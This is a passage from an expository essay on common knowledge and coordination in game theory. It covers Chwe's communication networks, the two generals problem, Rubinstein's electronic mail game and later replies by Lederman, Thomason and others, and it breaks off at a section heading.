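Dekel and Gul (1997), in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, were more critical. They had some doubts about Nash equilibrium even with two players, because each must be certain of the other's conjecture. With more than two, they had "serious doubts", because the theorem then needs either a common prior and common knowledge of the conjectures, or an assumption of independence. They also questioned the common prior itself, since the players may never have shared the same information and the same probabilities. They concluded that economists should be cautious about relying on Nash equilibrium until theories of learning or evolution give it a better foundation.

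Aumann and Brandenburger could answer that they never meant to explain how equilibrium comes about. They describe their framework as a language for stating what players do and believe, and explicitly set aside the question of why. This is a fair defence of the theorems, but Dekel and Gul's objection still applies to anyone who uses the theorems to justify predicting an equilibrium.

The knowledge could also come from a leader who tells everyone what to do. Koessler discusses a game in which two players get 3 each if both choose T or both choose M, and nothing if one chooses T and the other M. A third option, B, gives a player at least 2 whatever the other does. A player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose T or M expects only 1.5 from either, and should choose B. If a leader publicly calls for T, each player has a reason to expect T from the other and can safely choose it. But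 Koessler adds that the players must first agree on a leader, which is another coordination problem.

### Chwe's square and kite

People can also learn about each other by talking, and what they learn depends on who talks to whom. Chwe (2003), in *Rational Ritual*, gives an example with four people considering a joint action such as a revolt. Each is willing to take part only if at least three people do, including herself. Before deciding, each tells her neighbours in a communication network how many participants she needs. She then takes part only if she can count on at least two others.

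Suppose the four are Liz, Robert, Cathy and Mark, arranged in a square in that order. Liz talks to Robert and Mark but not to Cathy, who is opposite her. She learns that both her neighbours would join a group of three, so she knows enough people are willing. The other three know this too.

Yet nobody acts. For all Liz knows, Cathy would never take part. Robert talks to Cathy, so he would know this and would need both Liz and Mark to join him. But he doesn't talk to Mark and couldn't be sure that Mark was willing, so he would stay at home. Mark would do the same, because he doesn't talk to Robert. Liz can't rule this out, so she can't count on either of them and stays at home too. The other three are in the same position. The fact that at least three people are willing is mutual knowledge of order 1 but not of order 2.

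If the links instead form a kite, Liz, Robert and Mark all talk to one another, and Cathy talks only to Mark. Liz again knows that Robert and Mark are willing, but she now also knows that they know this about each other. It is common knowledge among the three that they are all willing, so they act. Cathy stays at home because she has heard only from Mark and cannot tell whether a third person will join them.

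Both networks have four links, and Liz and Robert each have two neighbours in both. The kite does better only because Liz's neighbours talk to each other. Liz and her neighbours also coordinate without knowing anything about how Cathy will behave, so they need common knowledge only among the three of them.

Even in the triangle, common knowledge of willingness only makes it possible to act. If each person expected the other two to stay at home, each would be right to stay at home too. The three must still expect one another to act, so the question of where their conjectures come from remains.

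Chwe's *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action* extends the argument to larger networks. It finds that cliques, groups in which everyone talks to everyone else, create common knowledge that is sufficient for collective action and in some sense necessary. His *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks* (2000) describes how action can then spread beyond the first group. People join in stages, and those in each stage need common knowledge among themselves and information about the earlier stages. For example, if Cathy could learn about the whole triangle, she could safely join it, and its members would not have to know anything about her.

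The model could explain a puzzle about social movements. News travels faster through acquaintances than through close friends, because close friends tend to know the same people. Yet Doug McAdam found that volunteers for the 1964 Mississippi Freedom Summer were more likely to take part if they had a close tie to another potential participant, while weaker ties made no difference. In *Rational Ritual*, Chwe argues that close friends can form common knowledge because they are more likely to know one another's friends, as in the kite.

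This evidence also fits the simpler idea that close friends have more influence on each other. In a later analysis, McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen found that the effect of close ties disappeared once they accounted for membership of organisations. Chwe replies that close ties and membership may both be signs of belonging to a group whose members have common knowledge of their willingness to act. He proposes testing this by asking participants whether the friends who took part with them also knew each other.

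## Why does no number of messages bring common knowledge?

In Chwe's networks, a person's messages always reach her neighbours, and she knows that they do. When messages can get lost, the sender of each one can't be sure it arrived. This doubt stops two people from ever reaching common knowledge by exchanging messages, even if every message arrives.

### The two generals

Gray (1978) gave the problem its best-known form in *Notes on Data Base Operating Systems*, three years after Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber described a similar problem involving two groups of gangsters. Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if both attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The two generals have not agreed on a plan, and neither will attack unless he is sure the other will too. They can communicate only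 by sending a messenger through the valley. The trip normally takes an hour, but he could get lost in the dark or be captured. On this night he gets through every time, and the puzzle is how long the generals will need to arrange an attack.

Messages that might not arrive can't create common knowledge, however many are sent, because whoever sent the last one doesn't know whether it got through. Suppose General A sends a message proposing to attack at dawn, and General B reads it. A doesn't know that he has read it, and he would stay in camp if it hadn't arrived, so she will not attack until she hears back. B understands this and sends a confirmation. When it arrives, A knows that B has her proposal. But B doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, and he knows that she will not attack without it. A can confirm that she received it, but then she will be the one waiting for an answer.

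This rules out only one way of exchanging messages. A protocol is a rule for what each general sends and whether that general attacks, given what that general has sent and received so far. No protocol works, which we can prove by removing the last message. Suppose that some protocol sometimes leads the generals to attack and never leads one of them to attack alone. Choose a night with the fewest messages delivered among all the nights on which they would attack.

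1. At least one message arrives that night. The generals started without a plan, so they would not attack if they had heard nothing from each other.
2. Take the last message to arrive, and suppose that General A sent it. Now imagine that this message got lost, along with anything either general sent afterwards. General A would notice no difference, because she received nothing later in either case. She would therefore still attack.
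3. Since the protocol never leads a general to attack alone, General B would attack as well, even though he had not received the message.
4. The generals would then attack on a night when fewer messages arrived. But we chose a night on which the number was already as small as possible, so there can be no such protocol.

The same argument works if General B sent the last message, but it depends on the generals having no plan at the start. If they had agreed the day before to attack at dawn, they could do so without sending any messages.

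### Why the generals would need common knowledge

The proof shows that the generals cannot attack, but it doesn't mention what they know about each other. Halpern and Moses explained the failure in terms of common knowledge, using two further results.

They call each way the night could go a run. A run specifies which messages the generals send, when they send them and which ones arrive. A general's history is what she started with and everything she has sent and received, with the times if she has a clock. She knows a fact if it is true in every run that would have given her the same history. This is the partition model again, with runs in place of states.

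A protocol is correct if neither general ever attacks without the other. Halpern and Moses first showed that generals who follow a correct protocol attack only when it is common knowledge between them that both are attacking.

1. Suppose both generals attack at dawn. Take any other run in which General A would have the same history at dawn. The protocol bases her decision on her history alone, so she attacks in that run too.
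2. Because the protocol is correct, General B also attacks in that run.
3. Both generals therefore attack in every run that General A considers possible, so she knows that both are attacking. By the same reasoning, General B knows it.
4. We can repeat these steps starting from any of the runs that the generals consider possible, then from the runs they would consider possible in those, and so on. Both generals attack in every run we can reach in this way. By Aumann's test, it is common knowledge that both are attacking.

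The second result, which Halpern and Moses proved, is that messages make no difference to what is common knowledge when communication is not guaranteed. They describe communication as not guaranteed if two conditions hold. It must always be possible that no more messages will arrive, and a general who receives nothing for some period must be unable to rule out that the other general received nothing in that period either. If a fact is then common knowledge at some time in one run, it is also common knowledge at that time in a run that began in the same way but in which no message arrived.

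This proof also removes the last message. Suppose a fact is common knowledge at dawn after ten messages have arrived, the last of them at General B's camp. General A has received nothing since, so she cannot rule out a run in which that message got lost and only nine arrived. We can therefore reach the nine-message run from the true one, along with every run reachable from it. A fact that is common knowledge must hold in every run we can reach from the true one, so it holds in all of these and is common knowledge in the nine-message run too. We can remove the ninth message in the same way, then the eighth, and so on until none are left.

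The two results explain why the generals never attack. They do not attack when no message arrives, so it cannot be common knowledge then that they are attacking. It therefore cannot become common knowledge when messages do arrive (the second result), and they cannot attack without common knowledge (the first).

Some facts can still become common knowledge during the night. Halpern and Moses point out that if the generals share a clock, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock. But this would happen whether or not any messenger arrived. Messages can't make anything else common knowledge, including the fact that General A has proposed an attack. The same is true if every message is sure to arrive eventually but there is no limit on how long it may take.

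### What the messages do achieve

In *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory*, Halpern (2018) writes that each successful trip by the messenger adds one level to what the generals know about each other. After the first trip, General B knows about the proposal. After the second, General A knows that B knows, and after the third, B knows that A knows that B knows. If a thousand messages arrive, the proposal is mutual knowledge of order 1,000.

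No finite order of knowledge is enough for the generals to attack. Whatever order they reach, they are still a finite number of steps from the run in which no message arrived, and in that run they don't attack. If a finite order were enough, as it is for the messy diners, the generals would only have to keep sending the messenger back and forth for long enough.

Fagin and colleagues show that the impossibility does not depend on the infinitely many levels in the definition of common knowledge, which nobody could acquire one at a time. Suppose each general can be in only a limited number of states of mind, as is true of any real computer. Common knowledge is then equivalent to mutual knowledge of some finite order, because at some point the generals cannot keep track of any more levels. The impossibility result still holds, so there is a finite order of knowledge that they cannot reach by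 sending messages.

According to Fagin and colleagues, the difficulty is that both generals must gain common knowledge at the same moment. If General A knows that something is common knowledge, General B must know it too, so neither can find out first. A message that might not arrive cannot give both generals this knowledge at once, because its sender learns nothing at the moment the other general receives it. A public announcement can, if everyone is certain to hear it at the same time.

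### What a correct protocol rules out

The generals' problem has no solution because a correct protocol must rule out every case in which a general attacks alone, however unlikely. Halpern and Moses doubt that real generals would insist on such a strict standard.

Halpern and Moses consider two ways of relaxing the requirement. First, the generals need not attack at the same moment, as long as if one attacks, the other eventually will. Halpern and Moses show that no protocol can guarantee even this. Second, the generals could require only that if one attacks, the other very probably will too. This is possible if messages are likely enough to arrive. Halpern and Moses consider it straightforward and leave the details to the reader.

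For example, suppose each messenger has a one in ten chance of getting lost, independently of the others. General A sends three messengers with the same proposal and attacks at dawn whatever happens. General B attacks if at least one messenger arrives. All three get lost once in a thousand times, so the attack succeeds 99.9 percent of the time. With five messengers, General A would attack alone once in 100,000 times.

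This protocol doesn't contradict either proof, because it is not correct in Halpern and Moses's sense. On the rare night when every messenger gets lost, General A attacks alone. She is therefore never certain that General B is attacking, and it is never common knowledge that both are. The impossibility result shows that the generals cannot have complete safety, but it doesn't rule out a plan that almost always works.

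Computer scientists usually pose the problem without giving a probability that a messenger gets lost. Halpern's reason is practical: messages in computer networks often get lost because too many arrive at the same place at once, and it is extremely hard to say how likely this is. The problem also leaves out payoffs. Halpern treats the generals as a team playing against nature, which determines whether the messages arrive. Both generals would get the highest payoff if they attacked together, less if neither attacked, and the least if only one did. He thinks adding these payoffs would raise no new issues.

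The payoffs do matter once we also know the probabilities. Suppose each general gets 1 if they attack together and 0 if neither attacks, and each loses 2 if only one attacks. The protocol with three messengers then gives each general an average of 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 2 = 0.997. A correct protocol gives each of them 0, because it never leads to an attack. A team that could choose its protocol in advance and stick to it would therefore choose the one with three messengers, despite the risk.

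### The electronic mail game

In a game that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1989, the players can take such risks, but each decides alone and only after seeing how the exchange of messages went. Lederman (2017) analyses the game in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, using a variant that Stephen Morris published in 2002.

Suppose Liz and Robert want to meet at the beach, but only if the weather there is fine. Fine and bad weather are equally likely, and only Liz can see which it is. Each cell lists Liz's payoff, then Robert's.

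| | Robert goes | Robert stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| Fine weather, Liz goes | 1, 1 | −2, 0 |
| Fine weather, Liz stays at home | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |
| Bad weather, Liz goes | −2, −2 | −2, 0 |
| Bad weather, Liz stays at home | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

Staying at home is safe and always gives a payoff of 0. Going gives 1 if the weather is fine and the other player goes too, and −2 otherwise. A player should therefore go only if the chance of a meeting in fine weather is at least two in three.

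If the weather is fine, Liz's computer automatically sends a message to Robert's. Whenever either computer receives a message, it sends one back. Each message has a one in ten chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. Each player then sees how many messages his or her own computer has sent, and decides whether to go.

| Liz's screen | Robert's screen | What happened | Probability |
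|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | The weather is bad | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | Liz's first message got lost | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | Robert's first message got lost | 0.045 |
| 2 | 1 | Liz's second message got lost | 0.0405 |
| 2 | 2 | Robert's second message got lost | 0.03645 |

The table goes on forever, and each row after the second is nine-tenths as likely as the one before. Each player sees only one screen, so neither can ever be sure which row is true. Robert cannot tell the first row from the second if his screen shows 0, and Liz cannot tell the second from the third if hers shows 1.

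We can now work out what rational players do, starting from the top.

**Liz's screen shows 0.** She knows that the weather is bad. She would lose 2 by going, so she stays at home.

**Robert's screen shows 0.** Either the weather is bad (probability 0.5) or Liz's first message got lost (probability 0.05), so he thinks the weather is bad with probability 10/11. If it is, he will lose 2 by going. Even in the best case for him, where Liz goes whenever her screen shows 1, his expected payoff from going is (10/11) × (−2) + (1/11) × 1 = −19/11, or about −1.73, so he stays at home.

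**Liz's screen shows 1.** She knows that the weather is fine, but she has had no reply. Either her message got lost (probability 0.05) or Robert's reply did (0.045), so she thinks hers got lost with probability 0.05/0.095 = 10/19. In that case, Robert's screen shows 0, and she knows that he will stay at home. Even if he would certainly go with a 1 on his screen, her expected payoff from going is only (10/19) × (−2) + (9/19) × 1 = −11/19, or about −0.58, so she stays at home too.

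**Robert's screen shows 1.** He knows that the weather is fine. Either his reply got lost, leaving Liz's screen at 1, or she received it and her second message got lost. The first is again more likely, by 10 to 9. If his reply got lost, Liz stays at home, as we have just seen, so he too can expect at most −11/19 from going, and he stays at home.

The same argument applies to each higher number in turn. When a player sees such a number, either the last message they sent got lost, or it arrived and the other player's answer got lost. The first is more likely, with probability 10/19, because the answer can only get lost if the message arrived. If the message got lost, the other player's screen shows a number at which we have already found that they stay at home. Going is therefore worth at most −11/19, and the player stays at home. So neither player goes to the beach, whatever number is on the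 screen.

The first two steps require only that each player is rational. As in the café game, each further step requires one more order of knowledge about the other player's rationality, so common knowledge of rationality is enough for every step. Each player's only rationalizable strategy is therefore to stay at home whatever happens, and the game's only Nash equilibrium is for both to do so.

Rubinstein's original payoffs also allow an equilibrium in which both players take the risky action in either state. Lederman prefers Morris's variant because it doesn't have this second equilibrium, which makes the result harder to avoid.

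### Why a sensible plan unravels

Liz and Robert get nothing if they follow Rubinstein's argument, but they could do much better with a simple plan. Liz goes whenever the weather is fine, and Robert goes if he has received at least one message. On a fine day, her first message arrives nine times out of ten, and they meet. Otherwise she goes alone. Her expected payoff on a fine day is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, and Robert's is 0.9.

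The plan resembles the generals' protocol with three messengers, and it would work if Liz had to follow it. But she decides after looking at her screen. If it shows 1, she has had no reply, and the chance that Robert got her message drops from 9/10 to 9/19, so she would rather stay at home. Without automatic replies, she would not have this reason to change her mind.

Suppose they revise the plan so that Liz goes only if her screen shows at least 2. When Robert's screen shows 1, the odds are 10 to 9 that his reply got lost, in which case Liz will not go. He would want to wait for a second message. Liz would then want to wait for another reply, and so on, because each player's extra caution gives the other a reason to be more cautious.

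This result depends on the size of the payoffs. If going alone meant losing only 0.5 instead of 2, Liz could expect (9/19) × 1 − (10/19) × 0.5 = 4/19 from going when her screen showed 1, so she and Robert would both keep to the original plan. When one message in ten gets lost, the plan unravels only if the loss from going alone is more than 0.9. In Rubinstein's original game, the loss from taking the risky action alone was also greater than the gain from taking it together.

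The argument also assumes that a player who stays at home doesn't care if the other makes a wasted trip. Suppose instead that they were a team like Halpern's generals, so that both lost 2 whenever only one of them went. When Liz's screen showed 1, going would still be worth −11/19 to her under the original plan, but staying at home would now be worth (9/19) × (−2) = −18/19, because Robert might be at the beach without her. She would go, and the plan would be an equilibrium. Both always staying at home would be an equilibrium too, so the players would still need some reason to expect the better one. But common knowledge of rationality would no longer force them to stay at home.

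A more reliable connection doesn't help. If only one message in a million gets lost, almost a million messages will arrive on an average fine day before one fails. But each player still knows that one did fail, and that it was slightly more likely to be their own last message than the reply to it. Going is worth at most about −0.5, so both players stay at home, even though Robert will almost certainly learn that the weather is fine and Liz will almost certainly learn that he knows.

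### Seventeen on the screen

Suppose the weather is fine, messages get lost one time in ten, and both screens show 17. Then 33 messages have arrived, and only Robert's last one got lost. At least 33 messages arrive on about 3 percent of fine days. Each arrival has added one order of mutual knowledge, so the fine weather is mutual knowledge of order 33. Yet Liz and Robert stay at home, as they would have if the first message had got lost.

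Lederman reports that Rubinstein found this highly counterintuitive. Lederman makes the same point by imagining the generals back at court, telling their queen that they were not ready to attack because they had exchanged only 17 messages.

If both players could see the beach, the fine weather would be common knowledge, and both going would be an equilibrium. Both staying at home would be another, since each would stay if they expected the other to, but two people who trusted each other to go would have no reason to hold back. In Rubinstein's game, mutual knowledge of order 33, or even 1,000,000, brings the players no closer to meeting than if Robert had received no message at all, even though we might expect such high orders to be almost as good as common knowledge.

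## Is it reasonable to hold back after many messages?

Rubinstein's players stay at home with 17 on both screens, and the two generals stay in camp however often the messenger gets through. Lederman treats both results as paradoxes. In the generals' case, he finds three claims that each look true but cannot all be:

- Rational generals attack only if they have common belief that both will attack.
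- Exchanging messages never gives them this common belief.
- It can be rational to attack after a few messages.

He uses "rational" here to mean only that an action makes sense. People often take this kind of risk, both in experiments and in ordinary life, so if we dropped the third claim and said that anyone who attacks is making a mistake, we would have to say the same of a great deal of familiar behaviour.

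We could instead drop the second claim and say that 17 messages do produce common belief. Lederman accepts that some people may lose track and think so. But he imagines a general who keeps careful track. She has just received her fourth message, so she knows that the other general has received three. She knows that he can't tell whether his latest message reached her, and that they therefore lack common knowledge. She decides that any sensible person would attack after three messages, so he will attack and she should too. This seems a good reason to attack, so Lederman rejects the first claim.

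### What the proof assumes

Halpern and Moses proved a version of the first claim for protocols that never let a general attack alone. Lederman objects that this builds in too much, because generals who decide for themselves have no such guarantee. His own version starts from two premises about each general:

- **Rationality:** a general who attacks believes that the other will attack.
- **Transparency:** a general who attacks believes that he or she is attacking.

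Let a mean that General A attacks and b that General B does. BelA(x) means that General A believes x, BelB(x) that General B does, and C(x) that x is common belief. Rationality is then a → BelA(b) and b → BelB(a), and transparency is a → BelA(a) and b → BelB(b). If I stands for all four statements together, the theorem is:

I, C(I) ⊢ (a ∧ b) → C(a ∧ b)

If the premises are true and are common belief, the generals attack together only if it is common belief that they are doing so. The proof establishes the orders of belief one at a time.

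1. Suppose both attack. By rationality and transparency, each believes that both are attacking.
2. Each also believes that the premises hold for both generals. Each can therefore repeat step 1 and conclude that both believe that both are attacking.
3. Every further repetition adds one order of belief about the attack and uses up one order of belief in the premises. If the premises are common belief, the repetitions never run out.

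Lederman showed that the theorem fails if the generals' belief in each other's rationality stops at some finite order, however high.

### The possible fanatic

Suppose the generals have never met, and each suspects the other may be a fanatic who would attack no matter how much the soldiers would suffer. Lederman's model has six possible situations.

| Situation | Who attacks | Who cannot tell it from the next one |
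|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both | General B |
| 2 | Both | General A |
| 3 | Both | General B |
| 4 | Both | General A |
| 5 | Only General A | General B |
| 6 | Neither | |

General A is a fanatic in situations 4 and 5, where she attacks although she can't rule out that General B will stay in camp. In situation 3 she is rational, because the only other situation she considers possible is 2, and both generals attack there. General B can't tell situation 3 from 4, so he doesn't know whether she is a fanatic. But she attacks in both, so he can safely attack too.

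Situation 1 is three steps from the nearest fanatic, so the generals there have mutual belief of order 2 that they are rational. It is four steps from situation 5, so they have mutual belief of order 3, and no higher, that they will attack. Both generals are rational and attack without common belief that they will attack. A long enough chain would raise both orders to any finite level.

If we stipulate that the generals have common belief in their rationality, they cannot attack, but Lederman denies that this revives the paradox. The intuition was that attacking can make sense for rational people, and rational people need not have common belief that they are rational. A rational person need not be certain of the laws of physics, and Lederman sees even less reason for her to be certain that a stranger is rational. He also leaves open that the mistake is to assume common belief in something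 else, such as that both generals put their separate beliefs together correctly.

The model proves that a rational attack is possible, but it doesn't explain why the generals would expect one. Lederman's version for the mail game goes further by including the probabilities. Suppose Liz and Robert can each be eager or cautious. Eager players go to the beach if their screen shows at least 1, and cautious players wait for at least 2. The types differ in what they believe about the other player.

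| Player | Probability that the other is eager | Probability that the other is cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Eager Liz | 1 | 0 |
| Cautious Liz | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Eager Robert | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Cautious Robert | 0 | 1 |

The payoffs and the chance of losing a message are the same as before. Eager Liz is irrational because she goes when her screen shows 1, even though her expected payoff from going is then −11/19. That payoff is negative for the same reason as in Rubinstein's game.

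Eager Robert is rational to go when his screen shows 1. Liz's screen then shows 1 or 2. If she is eager, she goes in either case. If she is cautious, she goes only if hers shows 2, so going is worth −11/19 to him on average. He expects 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−11/19) = 7/19 from going. Because he goes at 1, cautious Liz also expects 7/19 from going when her screen shows 2, so she goes. Cautious Robert is certain that Liz is cautious, so he goes at 2 as well.

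If Liz and Robert are both cautious, then both are rational and each is certain that the other is rational. They meet whenever the first three messages arrive, which happens on 73 percent of fine days. If their rationality were common knowledge, neither would ever go. They differ from Rubinstein's players only because Liz thinks Robert may be eager, and an eager Robert would think that she might be irrational.

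### Knowing the weather better than each other

In Lederman's example, the fine weather is mutual knowledge of a higher order than the players' rationality is. Takamiya and Tanaka (2006), in *Mutual Knowledge of Rationality in the Electronic Mail Game*, proved that two rational players can both go only under this condition, if it is common knowledge that Liz stays at home in bad weather.

Suppose both go when both screens show 2, so the fine weather is mutual knowledge of order 3. A rational Liz goes at 2 only if she thinks Robert might go at 1. He would go at 1 only if he thought she might go at 1, and she would do that only if she thought he might go at 0. But a rational Robert never goes at 0, because the weather is probably bad. So a player somewhere in this chain must be irrational. The chain has three steps, so the players' rationality can be mutual knowledge of order 2 at most.

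When both screens show 17, the fine weather is mutual knowledge of order 33. Players must still stay at home if their rationality is mutual knowledge of order 33 or more, but they may be able to go if it is mutual knowledge of a lower order. More messages about the weather can therefore help them, while more assurances that they are both rational can only hinder them. This is an example of the problem Bicchieri found at the high end of her dilemma, where players know too much about each other.

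The condition is not sufficient. In an example from Takamiya and Tanaka, Robert always stays at home if he is rational, but there is a tiny chance that he is an irrational type who always goes. Liz can never be sure that he is rational, but she still has no reason to go. They also construct cases in which the condition is sufficient, and in those cases everyone knows that some number of messages is enough for any player.

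In these cases, they calculate that with Liz and Robert's payoffs, the chance beforehand that one of the two is irrational must be at least 37 percent if no type ever waits for more than 1 on the screen. This minimum falls to 9 percent if the most cautious types wait for 2, and to 0.3 percent if they wait for 5. But if a wasted trip lost them 10 instead of 2, the chance would have to be at least 79 percent however long they were prepared to wait. So a slight doubt about rationality can make coordination possible when the risk is moderate, but not when it is severe.

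Takamiya and Tanaka add that Rubinstein's conclusion may be right where people have something close to common knowledge of rationality. They cite Stephen Morris, who sees the mail game as a sensible starting point for studying bank runs and currency crises, and doesn't think the game needs resolving.

### Messages people choose to send

Rubinstein's computers reply automatically, but people decide whether to reply. *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game* (Binmore and Samuelson, 2001) makes communication voluntary and costly. Liz can then send one message and go without expecting a reply. Robert's silence no longer gives her a reason to stay at home, so this plan, which unravelled in Rubinstein's game, is now an equilibrium.

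In another equilibrium the players ignore messages, and in others they exchange long strings of them. Binmore and Samuelson tested these equilibria for evolutionary stability, which means roughly that a way of playing would survive in a population if a few players tried something else. The equilibrium in which players ignore messages failed the test, but the ones with long exchanges passed.

Leaving aside the small costs of communicating, Liz and Robert can expect the following on a fine day.

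| What the players wait for | Liz's expected payoff | Robert's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Robert waits for one message, and Liz for nothing | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Robert waits for one message, and Liz for his reply | 0.63 + 0.18 = 0.81 | 0.81 − 0.18 = 0.63 |
| Robert waits for two messages, and Liz for his reply to the first | 0.57 | 0.73 |

Liz prefers to wait for one reply, because then she never goes alone. But if Robert insists on a second message, both do worse than if they had stopped at the first. Neither can fix this on their own, because as long as he waits for her second message, she is right to wait for his reply.

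De Jaegher (2007), in *Efficient Communication in the Electronic Mail Game*, argues that sensible players would not get stuck like this if they could send a later message without having received the one before. Suppose Robert never got Liz's invitation and sent no reply, but her "confirmation" arrives anyway. She would not have gone to the trouble of sending it if the weather were bad or if she planned to stay at home. He should therefore take it as a second attempt to meet him, and go. Once she can count on this, she no longer needs to wait for his reply. This kind of reasoning rules out all equilibria except those with one message or one message and a reply.

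This account convincingly explains why people don't confirm their confirmations forever, but not what a player should do in Rubinstein's game, where the computers have already replied and the number of messages is on the screen.

### Players who stop reasoning

Holding back also requires players to follow a very long argument. In *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*, Strzalecki (2014) used level-k reasoning to study players who can't. His level-0 players don't reason at all and always go, even in bad weather. Players at each higher level choose their best reply to what they believe about players at lower levels.

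Suppose first that each player expects the other to reason exactly one level less deeply. Every player will go after receiving enough messages, but one who reasons twice as deeply may need about twice as many, so no single number of messages is enough for everyone.

The result changes if players think they might be facing a much shallower reasoner. A level-0 Robert will go whatever his screen shows, but a level-1 Robert will go only if Liz's message arrived. A level-2 Liz whose screen shows 1 should therefore go if she thinks the chance that Robert is level 0 is at least 11/30, or about 37 percent. Strzalecki proved that there is a number of messages after which players at every level go, provided that deep reasoners don't keep giving more than about 63 percent probability to opponents who reason almost as deeply as they do.

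The result still holds even if up to a third of the players can reason without limit and know how common such players are. These players go because they expect the others to go. Players' beliefs about each other's limits therefore matter most, as in Lederman's model, where both players can reason without limit.

The weak point of this explanation is its assumption about level-0 players. If they never go, nobody does. Many level-k models assume that they choose at random, but everyone else still stays at home, because with these payoffs going is only worthwhile if level-0 players go more than two-thirds of the time. They don't have to go regardless of the messages, since Strzalecki's result also holds if they wait for some fixed number of them. But the theory has to start by assuming that people are expected to tend to go, and limited reasoning alone doesn't produce that expectation.

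### Five or more

Perhaps players stop counting. Liz might treat any number from 5 upwards as "plenty of messages" and go. If Robert does the same, she expects him to go nine times out of ten when she has plenty, because his number is below 5 only if hers is exactly 5 and her last message got lost. Her expected payoff from going is then 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. He never goes alone, so the plan is an equilibrium.

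The obvious objection is that the cut-off is arbitrary. Nothing in the game favours 5 over 4 or 20, and the players have to choose the same number or nearly the same. If Liz's cut-off were 5 and Robert's were 20, he would be at the beach only about 4 percent of the times she went. Choosing a cut-off is another coordination problem, although a focal point might solve it. The lowest cut-off, 1, would be best for both, because they would meet on 90 percent of fine days instead of the 39 percent they would manage with a cut-off of 5.

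The plan also depends on Liz not noticing when her screen shows exactly 5. If she notices, the odds are 10 to 9 that Robert's shows 4, and she should stay at home. If he suspects that she notices, he has a reason to stay at home at 5, and the same reasoning then applies at each higher number. Coarse counting works for people who really don't distinguish the numbers and who trust each other not to, but a careful player can't adopt it as a policy while still looking at the exact number.

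### Thomason's reply

The philosopher Thomason (2021), in *Common Knowledge, Common Attitudes, and Social Reasoning*, defends the claim that Lederman rejects. He first objects to the loose sense of "rational", because carelessness and wishful thinking can explain an action without making it rational. He compares the generals to a nervous driver at a dark junction who keeps looking left and right, because each time he looks one way he loses sight of the other. Eventually the driver loses patience and pulls out. Thomason thinks frustration explains this decision but doesn't make it rational.

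He also complains that Lederman never says how bad a defeat would be. If defeat would be a catastrophe and victory only moderately good, the generals should do nothing. If defeat would be a minor inconvenience and victory a triumph, they should attack without sending any messages. In cases between these, he argues, a general who was right not to attack at the start is no better off after any number of messages, because they give her no more reason to believe that the other will attack.

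Thomason is right about the stakes, and Takamiya and Tanaka's figures support him. His claim about the intermediate cases is harder to accept. The driver learns nothing lasting from looking again, but a general who receives a reply learns for certain that her proposal arrived. That gives her more reason to expect an attack unless the other general would ignore the proposal, and whether he would is what is in dispute.

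Thomason holds that how much evidence people require before believing something depends on what is at stake. He normally believes that his accountant has received his email, but he stops believing this when he realises that he could miss a deadline and pay a large fine. He believes it again if he learns that the deadline has moved. A general who attacks after a few messages may likewise have lowered her standards and formed a hopeful belief that she and the other general have mutual belief. In that case, her attack would not show that she could act without mutual belief. This is possible, but if people can acquire the belief whenever they need it to act, it is hard to find any behaviour that would count against Thomason's view.

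For the mail game, he suggests imagining two computer programs that only maximise their payoffs. He no longer finds it strange that they would stay at home. Lederman could agree, as long as the programs have common knowledge of how they both work, because he denies only that rational people must be like these programs.

### Everyday coordination

Many writers have taken the two puzzles to show that people need common knowledge to coordinate. Lederman quotes a 1995 textbook by Fagin, Halpern and colleagues that calls it "a prerequisite for day-to-day activities of coordination and agreement", though he thinks they meant this to apply only to their models. The theorems show that people who have common knowledge of their rationality and of the rest of the set-up will coordinate only if they have common knowledge that they will. When people do coordinate over an unreliable channel, we can just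 as well conclude that they lacked common knowledge of their rationality. Lederman compares inferring that coordination needs common knowledge to an engineer deciding that bridges have no length because a model treats objects as points.

Everyday failures are not good evidence for the stronger claim either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes one such failure, in which a pedestrian holds up traffic because she hasn't noticed that the light is red, to a breakdown in common knowledge. But the pedestrian herself didn't know the colour of the light. The drivers could have prevented the delay by making sure she knew, without anyone thinking about higher orders of knowledge.

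The puzzles show that people can't remove the last doubt by asking for one more confirmation, and that insisting on one can make coordination harder. De Jaegher sees this worry behind a rule of contract law. Someone who accepts an offer by letter is bound as soon as they post it, even before they hear that it arrived. Without such a rule, the parties might keep demanding acknowledgements of each other's acknowledgements, and the contract would never take effect.

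## How close to common knowledge is close enough?

In the mail game, mutual knowledge of order 33 did not help Liz and Robert, so counting orders is a poor way to measure how close people are to common knowledge. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) proposed another measure, which requires near-certainty at every order instead of certainty up to some order. An event is common p-belief if everyone gives it a probability of at least p, everyone gives a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and so on without end.

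Nobody could check all these levels one by one, but there is a shortcut, as there was for common knowledge. Monderer and Samet call an event p-evident if everyone gives it a probability of at least p whenever it happens. Suppose F is such an event, and whenever it happens everyone also thinks it at least p likely that the weather is fine. Then whenever F happens, everyone thinks it at least p likely that F has happened, and therefore that everyone thinks fine weather at least p likely. Repeating this step covers every level, so the fine weather is common p-belief whenever F happens. Conversely, whenever something is common p-belief, some such event has happened.

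The wording of the definition matters more than it does for common knowledge. An alternative definition would require that Liz thinks the event likely, thinks it likely that Robert thinks it likely, thinks it likely that he thinks it likely that she does, and so on. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris 1999) showed that an event can almost always meet this alternating condition, even for p close to 1, yet never be common belief at any given level above one half. The two conditions differ because a person can think two things are each 60 percent likely without thinking it 60 percent likely that both are true.

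### One message or many

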